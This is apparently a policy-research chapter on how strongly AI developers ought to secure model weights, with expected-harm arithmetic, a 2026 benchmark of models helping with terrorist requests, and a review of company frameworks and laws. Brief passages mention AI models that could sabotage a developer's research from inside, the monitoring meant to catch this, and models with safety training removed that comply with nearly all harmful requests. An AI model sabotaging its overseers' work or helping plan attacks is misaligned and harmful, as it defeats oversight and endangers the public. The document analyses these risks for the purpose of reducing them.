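These paths matter only if someone who obtains the model wants to use it for mass harm. A few groups, including Aum Shinrikyo, have wanted to kill on that scale. Al-Qaeda worked on anthrax before 2001, and Islamic State made and used chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria. Most terrorists, however, have chosen guns, knives, vehicles and simple bombs.

Their known uses of AI mostly fit this pattern. The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. Investigators said that the bomber of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May had used an AI chat program for similar research. By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorists' use of technology, had counted more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI served as an assistant. These involved at least 11 tools and were linked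 to more than 70 deaths. People with such aims can evidently find help without a stolen frontier model.

The same organisation ran a pilot benchmark that July to measure how much help models would give. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests covering 26 kinds of terrorist misuse. Each test was one written request and one answer, with no follow-up or attempt to trick the model. The requests came in three versions, in which the user stated a harmful purpose, gave no purpose or claimed to be a researcher. To measure uplift, the testers compared the model's answer with what a competent person would find through equivalent web searches, which were run by software.

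Nearly a third of the responses gave meaningful help beyond the search results. The models refused 57% of the time, and another 15% of the time they warned that the request was dangerous but answered anyway. Compliance rose from 17% when the user stated a harmful purpose to 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. The models refused around 80% of requests about explosives but complied with about two-thirds of requests about avoiding detection or using AI agents to plan and act. Two models with their safety training removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

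The benchmark graded written answers, so it does not show how many users could carry out an attack with them. Its results bear on premise 4 in two opposite ways. A stolen model with its refusals removed would probably help with almost anything its user asked. But models that anyone can download already give a good deal of help with ordinary terrorism, so a theft would add most for the rare group that wanted something beyond those models' abilities.

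Some researchers doubt that many terrorist groups would adopt a frontier model. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin argued in 2026 that terrorists favour technology that is cheap, accessible and simple, and that AI makes them more efficient without transforming what they can do. A stolen model that needs dozens of data-centre chips and a team of engineers suits them poorly. The same model would suit them much better if someone else hosted it without safeguards and let anyone open an account.

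### A chain of probabilities from theft to attack

An invented example shows how the steps combine. Suppose a theft has already happened. The chance that it causes a mass-casualty attack to succeed is

P = s × g × a × u.

Here s is the chance that the weights spread beyond the thief, g is the chance that a group seeking mass deaths then gets a copy running, a is the chance that this group attempts an attack, and u is the model's uplift. Each value is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

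| Step | A careful state keeps the weights | A criminal gang offers them for sale | Someone publishes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights spread beyond the thief (s) | 5% | 50% | 100% |
| A hostile group gets a copy running (g) | 10% | 20% | 80% |
| The group attempts an attack (a) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Uplift (u) | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Chance of an added successful attack (P) | 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 | 0.8%, or 1 in 125 |

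If a successful attack does $100 billion of damage, the expected harm is $5 million in the first case, $100 million in the second and $800 million in the third. The last two steps are the same in all three cases, so the 160-fold difference comes from how widely the weights spread and how easily a hostile group can get them. An insider who planned an attack would not depend on either factor, so such insiders matter even if they are rare.

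If uplift (u) is close to zero, the product is close to zero even after the weights are published. A developer deciding how well to guard a model therefore needs to consider both what the model could add to an attack and where its weights might go after a theft.

### Why the number of holders matters

The table allows for only one hostile group, but a sale or publication could supply many. If each of n groups has the same chance q of carrying out an attack because of the model, the chance that at least one succeeds is

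1 − (1 − q)^n.

In the example, q is a × u, or 1%. The chance of at least one attack is therefore 1% with one group, about 10% with ten and about 39% with 50.

This calculation assumes that the groups succeed or fail independently. If they all need the same material and suppliers refuse to sell it, they will tend to fail together, and extra copies will add less danger. There may also be far fewer than 50 groups that want to kill on this scale, though nobody can count the individuals who do.

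The danger can also depend on a very small minority of the people who hold the weights. Suppose one person in 10,000 would use a dangerous model to attempt mass murder. If five people chosen at random get copies, the chance that at least one of them would do so is about 0.05%. If 50,000 people get copies, the chance is more than 99%. Laws and threats of retaliation could restrain nearly everyone in the larger group and still not prevent an attempt.

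The same arithmetic applies to states that might let a stolen model leak. If each has a 5% chance per year of letting the weights leak, the chance of a leak in a given year is 5% when one state has them and about 23% when five do. Preventing another theft is therefore still worthwhile after one state has obtained the weights.

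## Why the danger of a model, and not its value, sets the security it needs

A developer could decide how strongly to protect a model's weights based on the money the model earns, its contribution to a country's lead in AI, or the harm it could help people do. Companies often give more than one of these reasons. For example, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind says that keeping attackers away from weights both prevents misuse and protects intellectual property.

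These reasons can justify different levels of security because H, the expected harm from a theft, is a different loss under each. Under the commercial rationale, H is the developer's lost income. Under the strategic rationale, it is a country's lost lead. Under the nonproliferation rationale, it is the harm that new holders of the model would do to third parties.

The security a model needs depends on how much danger its theft would create, not on its price. If a thief copied a model that writes advertisements and sold access at half price, the developer would lose customers, but nobody would be in danger. Price and national advantage still matter indirectly, because a valuable model is often a capable one and may attract more skilled thieves.

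### Losses that fall on outsiders

Developers already have good reason to guard against their own losses. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) puts the training cost of commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, which gives owners a large incentive to prevent leaks. They have less reason to prevent externalities, which are harms to people outside the business. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) predicted that AI companies would spend too little on preventing such harms, some of which could be too large for any company or insurer to cover.

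Suppose the theft of a model's weights would cost its developer $1 billion in lost business and do $9 billion of expected harm to other people. A measure that lowers the chance of theft by ten percentage points is worth $100 million to the developer and $1 billion to society. If the measure costs $300 million, a developer that considers only its own losses will not buy it. If the same model were harmless to outsiders, the measure would be worth only $100 million in total, and the developer would be right not to buy it. Outside pressure for better security is therefore most useful when a model is dangerous, regardless of how much it earns.

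Gopal and colleagues suggest that governments could instead hold developers who release model weights, or fail to secure them, liable for damage above a certain level. Developers who release weights would also have to buy insurance priced according to the model's biological capabilities. Insurers would then have a reason to measure the danger carefully, and a developer could lower its premium by making the model safer.

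However, liability works badly for the largest disasters. An article in Lawfare explains that a company's liability is effectively capped at what it can pay, and that victims absorb the rest. A company worth $50 billion could cover at most 5% of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage also points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that the public may never learn of a hack, so the company might pay nothing even if users and national security suffer.

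Another remedy, recommended by Gekker and colleagues, is public investment in security measures that individual companies can't justify commercially. The externality argument supports such spending for dangerous models, but it gives taxpayers much less reason to pay for protecting a company's profits.

### Why strong security needs a trigger

Basic security is so little burden that developers can apply it to every model without measuring the model's danger. The higher levels are much more burdensome, mainly because they slow down research, so developers need to measure danger to decide which models require them. Brundage gives the example of letting fewer employees use the weights, which makes it harder for the rest to contribute. A company could not sustain a measure that slowed its research by half or drove its researchers to a competitor.

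The burden is heaviest for small developers. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, reports that a company of about 30 people was concerned it might have to stop its research and put the whole team to work on security to meet the proposed requirements. Painter is policy director at METR, which advises companies on such policies.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes criteria for when costs like these are justified. A tripwire is a capability that triggers stronger protection. It should be connected to a plausible way of causing harm, and the potential damage should be so great that the harm prevented outweighs the protection's downsides, including delays to useful applications. Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood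 of more than $10 billion. If cheap measures can deal with a risk, developers should take them, and no tripwire is needed.

Karnofsky also counts only the damage that would remain after people have adapted. A model that is very good at fraud might not qualify, because banks could improve their defences after the first cases, before the losses became enormous.

Suppose a company spends $2 billion a year on research, and strong security slows the work by a fifth, at a cost of about $400 million a year. If the security lowers the yearly chance of theft by ten percentage points, it is worthwhile only when a theft would do more than $4 billion of expected harm. Ten such companies with harmless models would lose $4 billion a year in total without making the public safer. For this reason, the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) recommends that dangerous capabilities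 trigger the security requirements, which spares models without those capabilities from difficult and costly measures.

Protecting weights from the most capable thieves may require greater sacrifices than any company will accept. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic and led work on the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that he saw no plausible way to protect weights from state-backed attackers within about two years without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something with a similar effect, such as deploying models only in very limited settings. He thought it would be a mistake for Anthropic to do this alone.

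### Whether danger rises in steps

Some supporters of a danger-based trigger expect risk to jump once a model can guide a user through an entire attack. This expectation has some mathematical basis. Suppose an attack has ten steps, the user can't repair a mistake, and the model's help gives the user a chance r of completing each step. The chance of completing all ten is then r¹⁰.

| Chance of completing each step (r) | Chance of completing all ten (r¹⁰) |
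|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

Raising a model's reliability from 60% to 80%, an improvement of a third, makes success almost 18 times as likely. A model that is only slightly worse than a dangerous one might therefore add very little risk.

But the rise is steep rather than sudden, and differences in skill among real attackers would make it more gradual. A trained biologist may need help with only two of the ten steps, while a novice needs help with all of them, so a model becomes useful to different people at different times. In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices with AI tended to get further through each task but did not finish significantly more often, which also suggests gradual progress. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that a model would cross, since Anthropic's models have spent months in the "zone of ambiguity"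 between clearly low and clearly high risk.

The case for matching security to danger requires only that H increases with capability, not that it jumps at some point. Thresholds can still be useful when risk rises smoothly, because the strongest security measures, such as an isolated data centre, can't be adopted in small steps. Suppose moving from SL3 to SL4 costs $500 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft by ten percentage points. The move becomes worthwhile when H passes $5 billion, even if the model's capabilities don't jump at that point. A cheaper way to reach SL4 would lower that threshold.

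### One test for developers everywhere

A test for dangerous capabilities works the same way for any developer. A model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon is just as dangerous whether its owner is in San Francisco, Paris or Beijing. Painter said in early 2025 that up to 20 companies from around the world had signed commitments to publish policies of this kind, which made it possible to compare the safety and security plans of very different companies. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance can also accept the same rule, because those who think dangerous capabilities are far away can expect it to require nothing for a long time.

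An American official who wants to preserve the country's lead has reason to secure American weights, but little reason to help a Chinese company secure its own. An official worried about terrorists has reason to do both. Brundage notes that countries with better controls over nuclear weapons help others secure their stockpiles, and that the United States and Russia worked together to lock up weapons as the Soviet Union collapsed. The two countries were hardly allies, but neither stood to gain from a warhead going missing.

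Danger is harder to observe than price, though, and the company that measures it usually has to pay for the security that the result requires. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's systems lacked the capabilities that would trigger its higher security standards, although he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the same incentive. A training budget or a sales figure would be harder to dispute. These problems are a good reason to have outsiders check the tests, as Painter recommends, but a weaker reason to use price instead, because price measures the wrong loss and, however precise, would still direct security to the wrong models.

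### Five models under three rationales

The rationales support similar levels of protection for many models but very different levels for others. The table shows the level each would support for five hypothetical models.

| Model | Commercial rationale | Strategic rationale | Nonproliferation rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable, with no dangerous capability | Strong, up to the income at risk | Little, unless the state depends on that industry | Basic |
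| Small, cheap biology model with high uplift | Basic | Little | Very strong |
| Frontier model below every capability threshold | Strong | Strong | Basic, with preparation for its successors |
| Obsolete closed model above a threshold | Little | Little | Strong |
| Dangerous model with an open-weight equal | Little | Little | Little |

A model that makes films for advertisers might earn $3 billion a year. Its owner may want excellent security and is free to buy it. But a regulator concerned with mass harm has no reason to require more than basic security, because a theft would mainly harm the company that chose the level of protection.

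The small biology model is nearly the opposite. It might cost $500,000 to train, earn nothing, and sit on a university server. It is also easier to steal and use than a frontier model. At ten megabytes a second, copying two terabytes of frontier model weights would take more than two days, but copying a ten-gigabyte biology model would take about 17 minutes, so limits on how fast data can leave a building would do little to protect it. A thief could then run it on a single chip. Few university laboratories could afford SL3, let alone SL4. If the uplift is real, the laboratory might do better to leave the dangerous data out of training, ask a better-protected institution to host the model, or not build it at all.

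Basing security on a model's value would cost the most for the least gain in public safety when a frontier model is below every dangerous-capability threshold. Such a model may be the most expensive in the world and the basis of a country's lead in AI, but a thief could do little harm with it. The nonproliferation rationale still calls for some caution, because the developer's tests may have missed a dangerous capability and a thief could train the model further. The next model may also cross a threshold before the developer can build the protection it needs. RAND warned in 2024 that rapid progress in AI would require security investments to start immediately. A developer therefore has reason to start securing its data centres early, even though its current model doesn't need that protection.

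An obsolete model loses its value faster than its danger. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold each year. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $6 million to reproduce two years later. Customers would have left for newer models, and a rival state would have little use for the old one. But its advice about pathogens would be as good as before, and a group without $6 million and a team of engineers still could not reproduce it. Strong security would also cost unusually little, because nobody would need the model for daily work. The developer could keep one copy offline in a vault or delete the weights.

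The rationales agree, for different reasons, that the last model needs little security, since a thief would gain almost nothing by stealing it. The equally capable open-weight model has already removed most of its commercial and strategic advantage, and anyone who downloads the open-weight model can get the same dangerous help.

### Value as a sign of danger

One objection is that these examples are unusual, and that danger and value normally rise together. Frontier models are general, so the training that makes a model better at paid programming also makes it better at breaking into computers. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes companies' unreleased models as America's greatest technological advantage, and as the first to develop abilities in cyberattack and biological weapons design. If danger and value always rose together, a developer could protect its most dangerous models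 by protecting its most valuable ones.

For general frontier models, high value is a useful sign of possible danger. A developer that has just trained its best model should suspect new dangers and guard the weights carefully until it has tested them. But the link between value and danger weakens with time, because an obsolete model loses value and can still be dangerous, and it hardly exists for specialised models.

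Developers can also deliberately break the link between a model's value and its danger. Training a model on filtered data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, might remove much of its biological danger while keeping nearly all of its value. A developer that does this may need less security under a danger-based rule, which gives it a financial reason to make the model safer. A value-based rule would require the same security as before.

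### Value as a lure to thieves

Valuable models also attract more capable thieves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that closed models are on average more capable than open-weight ones, which makes them targets for attackers from amateur hackers to states. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* predicts that American companies' internal models will become attractive targets as China closes its narrow gap with the United States. A model that a leading state badly wants may need SL4 or SL5 security, while SL3 might protect an equally dangerous model that few people have heard of.

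This objection is partly right, because the measures a developer needs do depend on who is trying to break in. But danger sets how low the chance of theft has to be. If T is the most expected harm per year that society will accept from a model's theft, the highest acceptable chance of theft in a year is

p = T ÷ H.

Suppose T is $10 million. If a theft would do $10 billion of expected harm, the chance of theft must be no higher than 0.1% a year. If the expected harm is $100 million, the limit is 10%. A famous model and an obscure one with the same H have the same limit, though the famous one needs stronger defences to stay within it. If a model is famous but harmless, the limit is so loose that the public has little reason to care how many thieves it attracts, and the owner can decide how much to spend on stopping them.

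A model's commercial value may also be a weaker motive for theft than it seems. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a thief would rarely profit from selling public access to a stolen model. Even a state such as Russia lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices.

The thieves most attracted by a model's value are also not always those who add the most danger. In the earlier invented example, one in 20,000 thefts by a careful state led to an additional mass-casualty attack, compared with one in 1,000 thefts by a gang that offered the weights for sale. If the yearly chance of theft is 10% for the state and 1% for the gang, the gang still accounts for twice as much expected harm, at $1 million a year compared with $500,000. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly argues that theft by a rival superpower is concerning, but that the public release of weights that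 could help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat, because anyone could then use them, including terrorists. A developer that considered only its most powerful enemy might overlook an employee who wants to post the weights online.

Anthropic's policy shows what can happen when a company sets security by a model's danger and pays little attention to how its value attracts thieves. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the thieves that its ASL-3 security had to stop, though the weights were no less valuable than before. It reasoned that the biological danger in question came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards generally, was more likely to cause this than theft. Anthropic was right to reason from the danger, but it seems to have given too little weight to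 publication. One insider who posted the weights could give as many people access to an unguarded model as a jailbreak could, and Anthropic could not patch the copies.

### Research secrets

The same three rationales apply to research secrets, the unpublished methods that make models cheaper to train or more capable. The strategic rationale supports the broadest protection for these secrets. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* grants that it would matter little if GPT-4's weights were stolen, but argues that companies are already developing the breakthroughs behind much more powerful systems. It concludes that secrets need the highest security years before weights do. A company also has a commercial reason to protect these breakthroughs, although it will lose some whenever an employee joins a competitor.

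Under the nonproliferation rationale, a secret matters if it would let someone who otherwise couldn't build a dangerous model do so. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief who obtained two years of this progress could train an equally good model with an eighth of the computing, which would reduce the cost of a $400 million training run to $50 million. The saving would help a company or a state a good deal, but a terrorist group would still be far from having a model.

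But the danger can reach outsiders indirectly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that secrets could let people train powerful models with fewer resources, and that developers and governments may need to restrict the publication of high-risk secrets to prevent misuse. If $50 million is enough to train a dangerous model, more developers can do it, and some of them will be careless or publish the weights. The nonproliferation rationale therefore supports protecting a general training method when it would bring a dangerous capability within reach of many more developers, but not when it would only make a harmless product cheaper.

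Some secrets are dangerous even though they have almost no commercial value. For example, few customers would want a cheap way to restore the biology knowledge that a developer had filtered out of its models. But a hostile group might value it more than a new training method that saved a large company $1 billion.

Another reason to be selective is that secrecy hinders research, because researchers have to discuss methods to improve them. Brundage expects that protecting a large share of research secrets would be too burdensome, because a person can remember one and pass it on in a sentence or two. The higher levels of protection that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe could involve limits on remote work, travel and communication. They suggest that a company might reasonably choose the fourth level of security for its weights and only the second for its methods, if it thinks attackers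 are more likely to target the weights. That choice would be hard to defend under the strategic rationale. It makes more sense if the main fear is a small group that could run a stolen model but not train its own.

### Developers that a safety regime already binds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) separates a model's danger from its value as a reason for security. It recommends that, when AI can automate the work of large, top-tier research teams, developers across the industry have security roughly at SL4, designed to stop the strongest plausible thieves outside "a credible industry-wide safety regime". Developers inside the regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". The policy applies a similar limit to models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons.

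Suppose that companies in the United States and China join such a regime, along with their governments. If the strongest thieves outside it were criminal syndicates, SL3 might be enough where SL4 was needed before. The savings could be large, which would give developers a reason to want their competitors to join.

The clause makes sense only if the purpose of security is to prevent harm to third parties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that an ordinary thief does not face the reputational, legal and commercial constraints that push companies to deploy models safely. A member of the regime that stole a model would face them, and would have to test the model, apply safeguards and monitor its use. The theft would still be a crime and a commercial loss, but it might add little danger.

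Even under the nonproliferation rationale, the clause needs several conditions. Members would have to protect any weights they hold to the same standard, because each additional holder could leak them. The regime would also have to bind intelligence agencies and armed forces, since a company's promise does not restrain its government. If a rival leaves the regime, a developer can strengthen its security but can't recall weights the rival took while both were members.

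A developer that steals from another member has broken the law and probably hidden the theft, so its partners would have reason to doubt that it was following the safety rules. The clause is easier to accept as an advance judgment that members are unlikely to misuse one another's models than as permission to ignore a theft that has happened.

A government that wants to stay ahead could not normally accept the clause, because a rival that followed every safety rule would still gain the stolen model's economic and military uses, and the government would lose its advantage. Anthropic names "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power" in its own threshold as one of the dangers of automated research. A safety regime that dealt only with accidents and terrorism would leave that danger in place, so the threshold and the clause are in some tension.

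The answer could change if the government valued its lead only as a means to safety. Harjas, for example, wants American companies to have a lead they can use for safety work. If a credible regime gave every leading developer time for that work, the lead would matter less, and so would the theft. The government might also accept the clause if the regime limited military uses of AI as well as unsafe development, because the regime would then provide what the government wanted from the lead.

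Security against rivals might also encourage countries to race to build advanced AI. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a forum post, points out that winning such a race is worth less if the loser can steal the result, and better security would make the winner's lead last longer. The post presents this only as a possibility, and leaving weights easy to steal would be a poor way to discourage racing, since terrorists and criminals might steal them too. A regime of the kind Anthropic describes would let developers keep those thieves out without having to build every defence against one another.

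The clause concerns only the security that a developer owes to other people, so a company could still protect its weights against competitors for commercial reasons. It does not yet excuse anyone, because no credible safety regime binds the leading developers in all the main AI powers.

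## Capability thresholds for security in company policies and law

Without such a regime, the rules that tie a model's security to its danger are mainly ones that companies have written for themselves. A few laws now refer to those rules, but they mostly let the developer choose the level of security. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the oldest of the company rules, and Anthropic has revised it eight times in under three years.

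### Anthropic's if-then commitments, 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, was based on if-then commitments. If a model passed a stated capability threshold, such as being able to help make biological weapons, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards against both misuse and the theft of weights. It also promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The safeguards came in numbered sets called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which differ from RAND's SLs. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them. Within a few months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks.

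In October 2024, Anthropic revised its policy to specify which attackers ASL-3 security had to stop. They included criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and most employees, but not states that target the company with novel methods of attack. Anthropic also published a list of planned controls. Nobody would have standing access to the weights, and anyone who needed them would have to give a reason, get a colleague's approval and use a hardware key. Staff computers would run only approved software. The company would also plant fake weights as bait for intruders and sweep its offices for listening devices.

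Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 measures in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but, unlike with earlier models, it could not rule this out. Anthropic later wrote that the measures had proved feasible at a reasonable cost to the company. This case is the best evidence that a capability threshold can work, because the company wrote the rule before the model existed and tightened security without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold. But it was also the easiest test, because ASL-3 did not cover the thieves who are most expensive to stop.

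### Insiders and the argument over compliance

Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic changed a footnote in the policy. ASL-3 security had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, defined as people with continuing access to systems that process weights, or the ability to request temporary access. Anthropic argued that jailbreaks were the likelier route to biological misuse. It also argued that the main danger from automated AI research was that AI systems would sabotage the company's work from the inside, which generally did not depend on anyone stealing weights.

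Anthropic called the revision minor. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagreed, complaining that the company had quietly weakened its own requirement at the last minute in order to meet it. The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic would have failed the older standard. But the footnote excluded the people best placed to copy the weights, and the timing made it hard for outsiders to treat the change as an ordinary correction.

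A second dispute followed in November 2025, when Oliver Habryka, whose organisation runs the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably violating even the revised policy. The company had promised to protect its weights from corporate espionage teams, but kept copies in data centres belonging to Amazon and Google, whose staff control the machines. Habryka doubted that Anthropic could stop a determined team inside either company. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security, replied that ASL-3 protections covered everywhere the company deployed its models, including the cloud, but that he could not discuss particular partnerships.

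Neither side could prove its case in public, partly because the policy did not settle whether a cloud provider counts as a corporate spy, and partly because the dispute involved contracts and controls that Anthropic had good reason to keep secret. A rule that names the thieves a company must stop has a clear aim, but outsiders cannot check whether the company has achieved it without access to such details.

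### The 2026 rewrite

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry recommendations alone. It gave three reasons: the "zone of ambiguity" in its test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and higher-level requirements that one company might find impossible to meet. It could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to make compliance easy, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

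The main argument concerns collective action. If one careful developer stopped to build better protection while others carried on, Anthropic wrote, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A simple calculation shows how this applies to weights. Suppose three developers have equally dangerous models, and each has a 10% chance per year of losing its weights. The chance that thieves get at least one model is

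1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%.

If one developer lowers its own chance to 1%, the total falls only to about 20%, and by less if the thieves turn to the other two. If all three do it, the total falls to about 3%. One company's effort therefore reduces the risk much less than a common standard would. It still removes about a quarter of the risk in this example, so the argument is a stronger reason to think one company can't solve the problem alone than to think it needn't try.

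Some promises in the rewrite depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their overall level of protection or delay until it can. Both promises rely on Anthropic's own judgment of what its competitors have.

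### What version 3.4 requires at each threshold

Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, has four thresholds. For each one, Anthropic lists its own plans beside its recommendations for the industry.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommended security for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons: significant help to people with a basic technical background | Maintain or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft, and a strong argument that theft will not make individuals or small teams significantly more dangerous |
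| Novel chemical or biological weapons: a substitute for scarce world-leading experts | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Roughly SL4 |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: models that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage | Describe capabilities, behaviour and monitoring in regular risk reports | No level for theft; internal restrictions and monitoring against sabotage by the AI |
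| Automated research: models that replace or dramatically speed up large research teams | Ambitious security research; central logs of AI development; outside review | Roughly SL4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

SL4 appears twice, both times as a recommendation. Anthropic's plan for automated research includes projects aimed at "unprecedented levels of security against the world's best-resourced attackers", but it does not require the company to reach a specific security level before training or using a model that can do such research.

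The recommendations also cover the people whom the 2025 footnote excluded. Once AI can automate research, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious employees with the greatest possible access could not do much more to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require limits on its chief executive and most privileged engineers.

Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although direct tests give the clearest evidence of danger in that area. The company has restricted Mythos Preview and its successors because of their hacking ability, but the policy does not make the protection of their weights depend on that ability.

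A model meets the threshold for novel weapons if it can give a team help that would otherwise require one of a small number of specialists, perhaps a few hundred. The threshold assumes, unusually, that the team's alternative is the best AI models of 2023, which keeps it from rising each time a competitor releases a dangerous model. But this baseline does not measure how much stealing the model would add to the danger today, because a recent open-weight model may already give the same help.

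### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also ties security to capability. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making known weapons, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. OpenAI must then protect the model with security controls that meet its own High standard. The standard includes restricted access, layered defences and outside audits, but it doesn't name a RAND level or a class of thief that the controls must stop. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, which it had not done when it published the framework.

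Like Anthropic, OpenAI has applied a threshold as a precaution. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, without definite evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI also says it may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm publicly that the risks had changed, and would have to stay more protective than the other developer.

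Google DeepMind makes the most direct use of RAND's scale. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends SL2 for models that seriously help with biological attacks or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that can fully automate it. The company describes these as minimum levels for the whole field and argues that they will protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them.

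The order of these levels is odd from a nonproliferation standpoint. SL2 is meant to stop lone professional hackers, and SL3 is the first level meant to stop well-resourced terrorist organisations. The minimum for a model that could help such an organisation make a pathogen is thus lower than the level designed to keep that organisation out, though Google's actual security may be well above the minimum. The higher levels for AI research make more sense if the main worry is a rival state or developer, which has the chips to use such a model.

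### Laws that count computing power

Legislators have mostly relied on quantities that companies already record, such as the number of calculations used to train a model, instead of capability thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and it requires the developer to give such a model adequate cybersecurity. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply. Developers who sign it must set a security goal that names the thieves they intend to stop, including insiders and outsiders not backed by states, and must take account of their models' current and expected capabilities. An earlier draft set SL3 as the minimum goal, but the final text lets the developer choose the level.

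The Code also contains the clearest legal version of premise 5. A developer need not meet the security commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. Otherwise the duty lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, even if customers have stopped using the model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties apply to developers of these models whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights and how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. But the law sets no minimum level of security, whatever a model's capabilities, so a company could comply by publishing a weak plan and following it.

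In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed going further in its *Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly for the US federal government. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would need a security programme "scaled to the consequences of compromise" and robust to outsiders and insiders. They would also have to run regular trial break-ins and tell a government agency what kinds of weakness they found. Outside evaluators who received versions of a model with fewer safeguards would have to protect that access too.

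The proposal uses money and computing power to decide which companies the law covers, and danger to decide how much security they need. That division is sensible because an official can verify a budget more easily than a biological capability. The proposal doesn't settle who decides what the consequences of a theft would be. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may one day need less computing power, and suggests that lawmakers might then switch to a capability threshold.

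The rules for theft itself also vary. Under SB 53, the theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Anthropic's proposal would count the theft alone and give the developer 15 days to report it. Signatories of the European Code have five days to report a serious breach in which weights leave the company. California's definition fits badly with the nonproliferation argument, because by the time a stolen model has hurt someone, the period when a warning would have helped the authorities most has passed.

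In January 2025, the Biden administration took another approach with a rule that placed export controls on the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ calculations or more. Companies would have needed a licence to send these weights to many countries and would have had to meet security conditions to store them abroad. The rule exempted open-weight models and closed models less capable than the best open-weight model. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

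| Rule | What triggers security | Security required |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Capability | ASL-3 as a company plan; roughly SL4 at two thresholds as a recommendation |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Capability | OpenAI's own High standard |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Capability | SL2, SL3 or SL4 as a recommendation |
| EU Code of Practice | Computing power, then capability | A goal the developer sets, covering at least non-state thieves and insiders |
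| California's SB 53 | Nothing; computing power and revenue trigger disclosure | Whatever the developer publishes |
| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | Computing power, with revenue or spending | Scaled to the harm a theft would do |
| Rescinded US export rule | Computing power | Licences and conditions for sending weights abroad |

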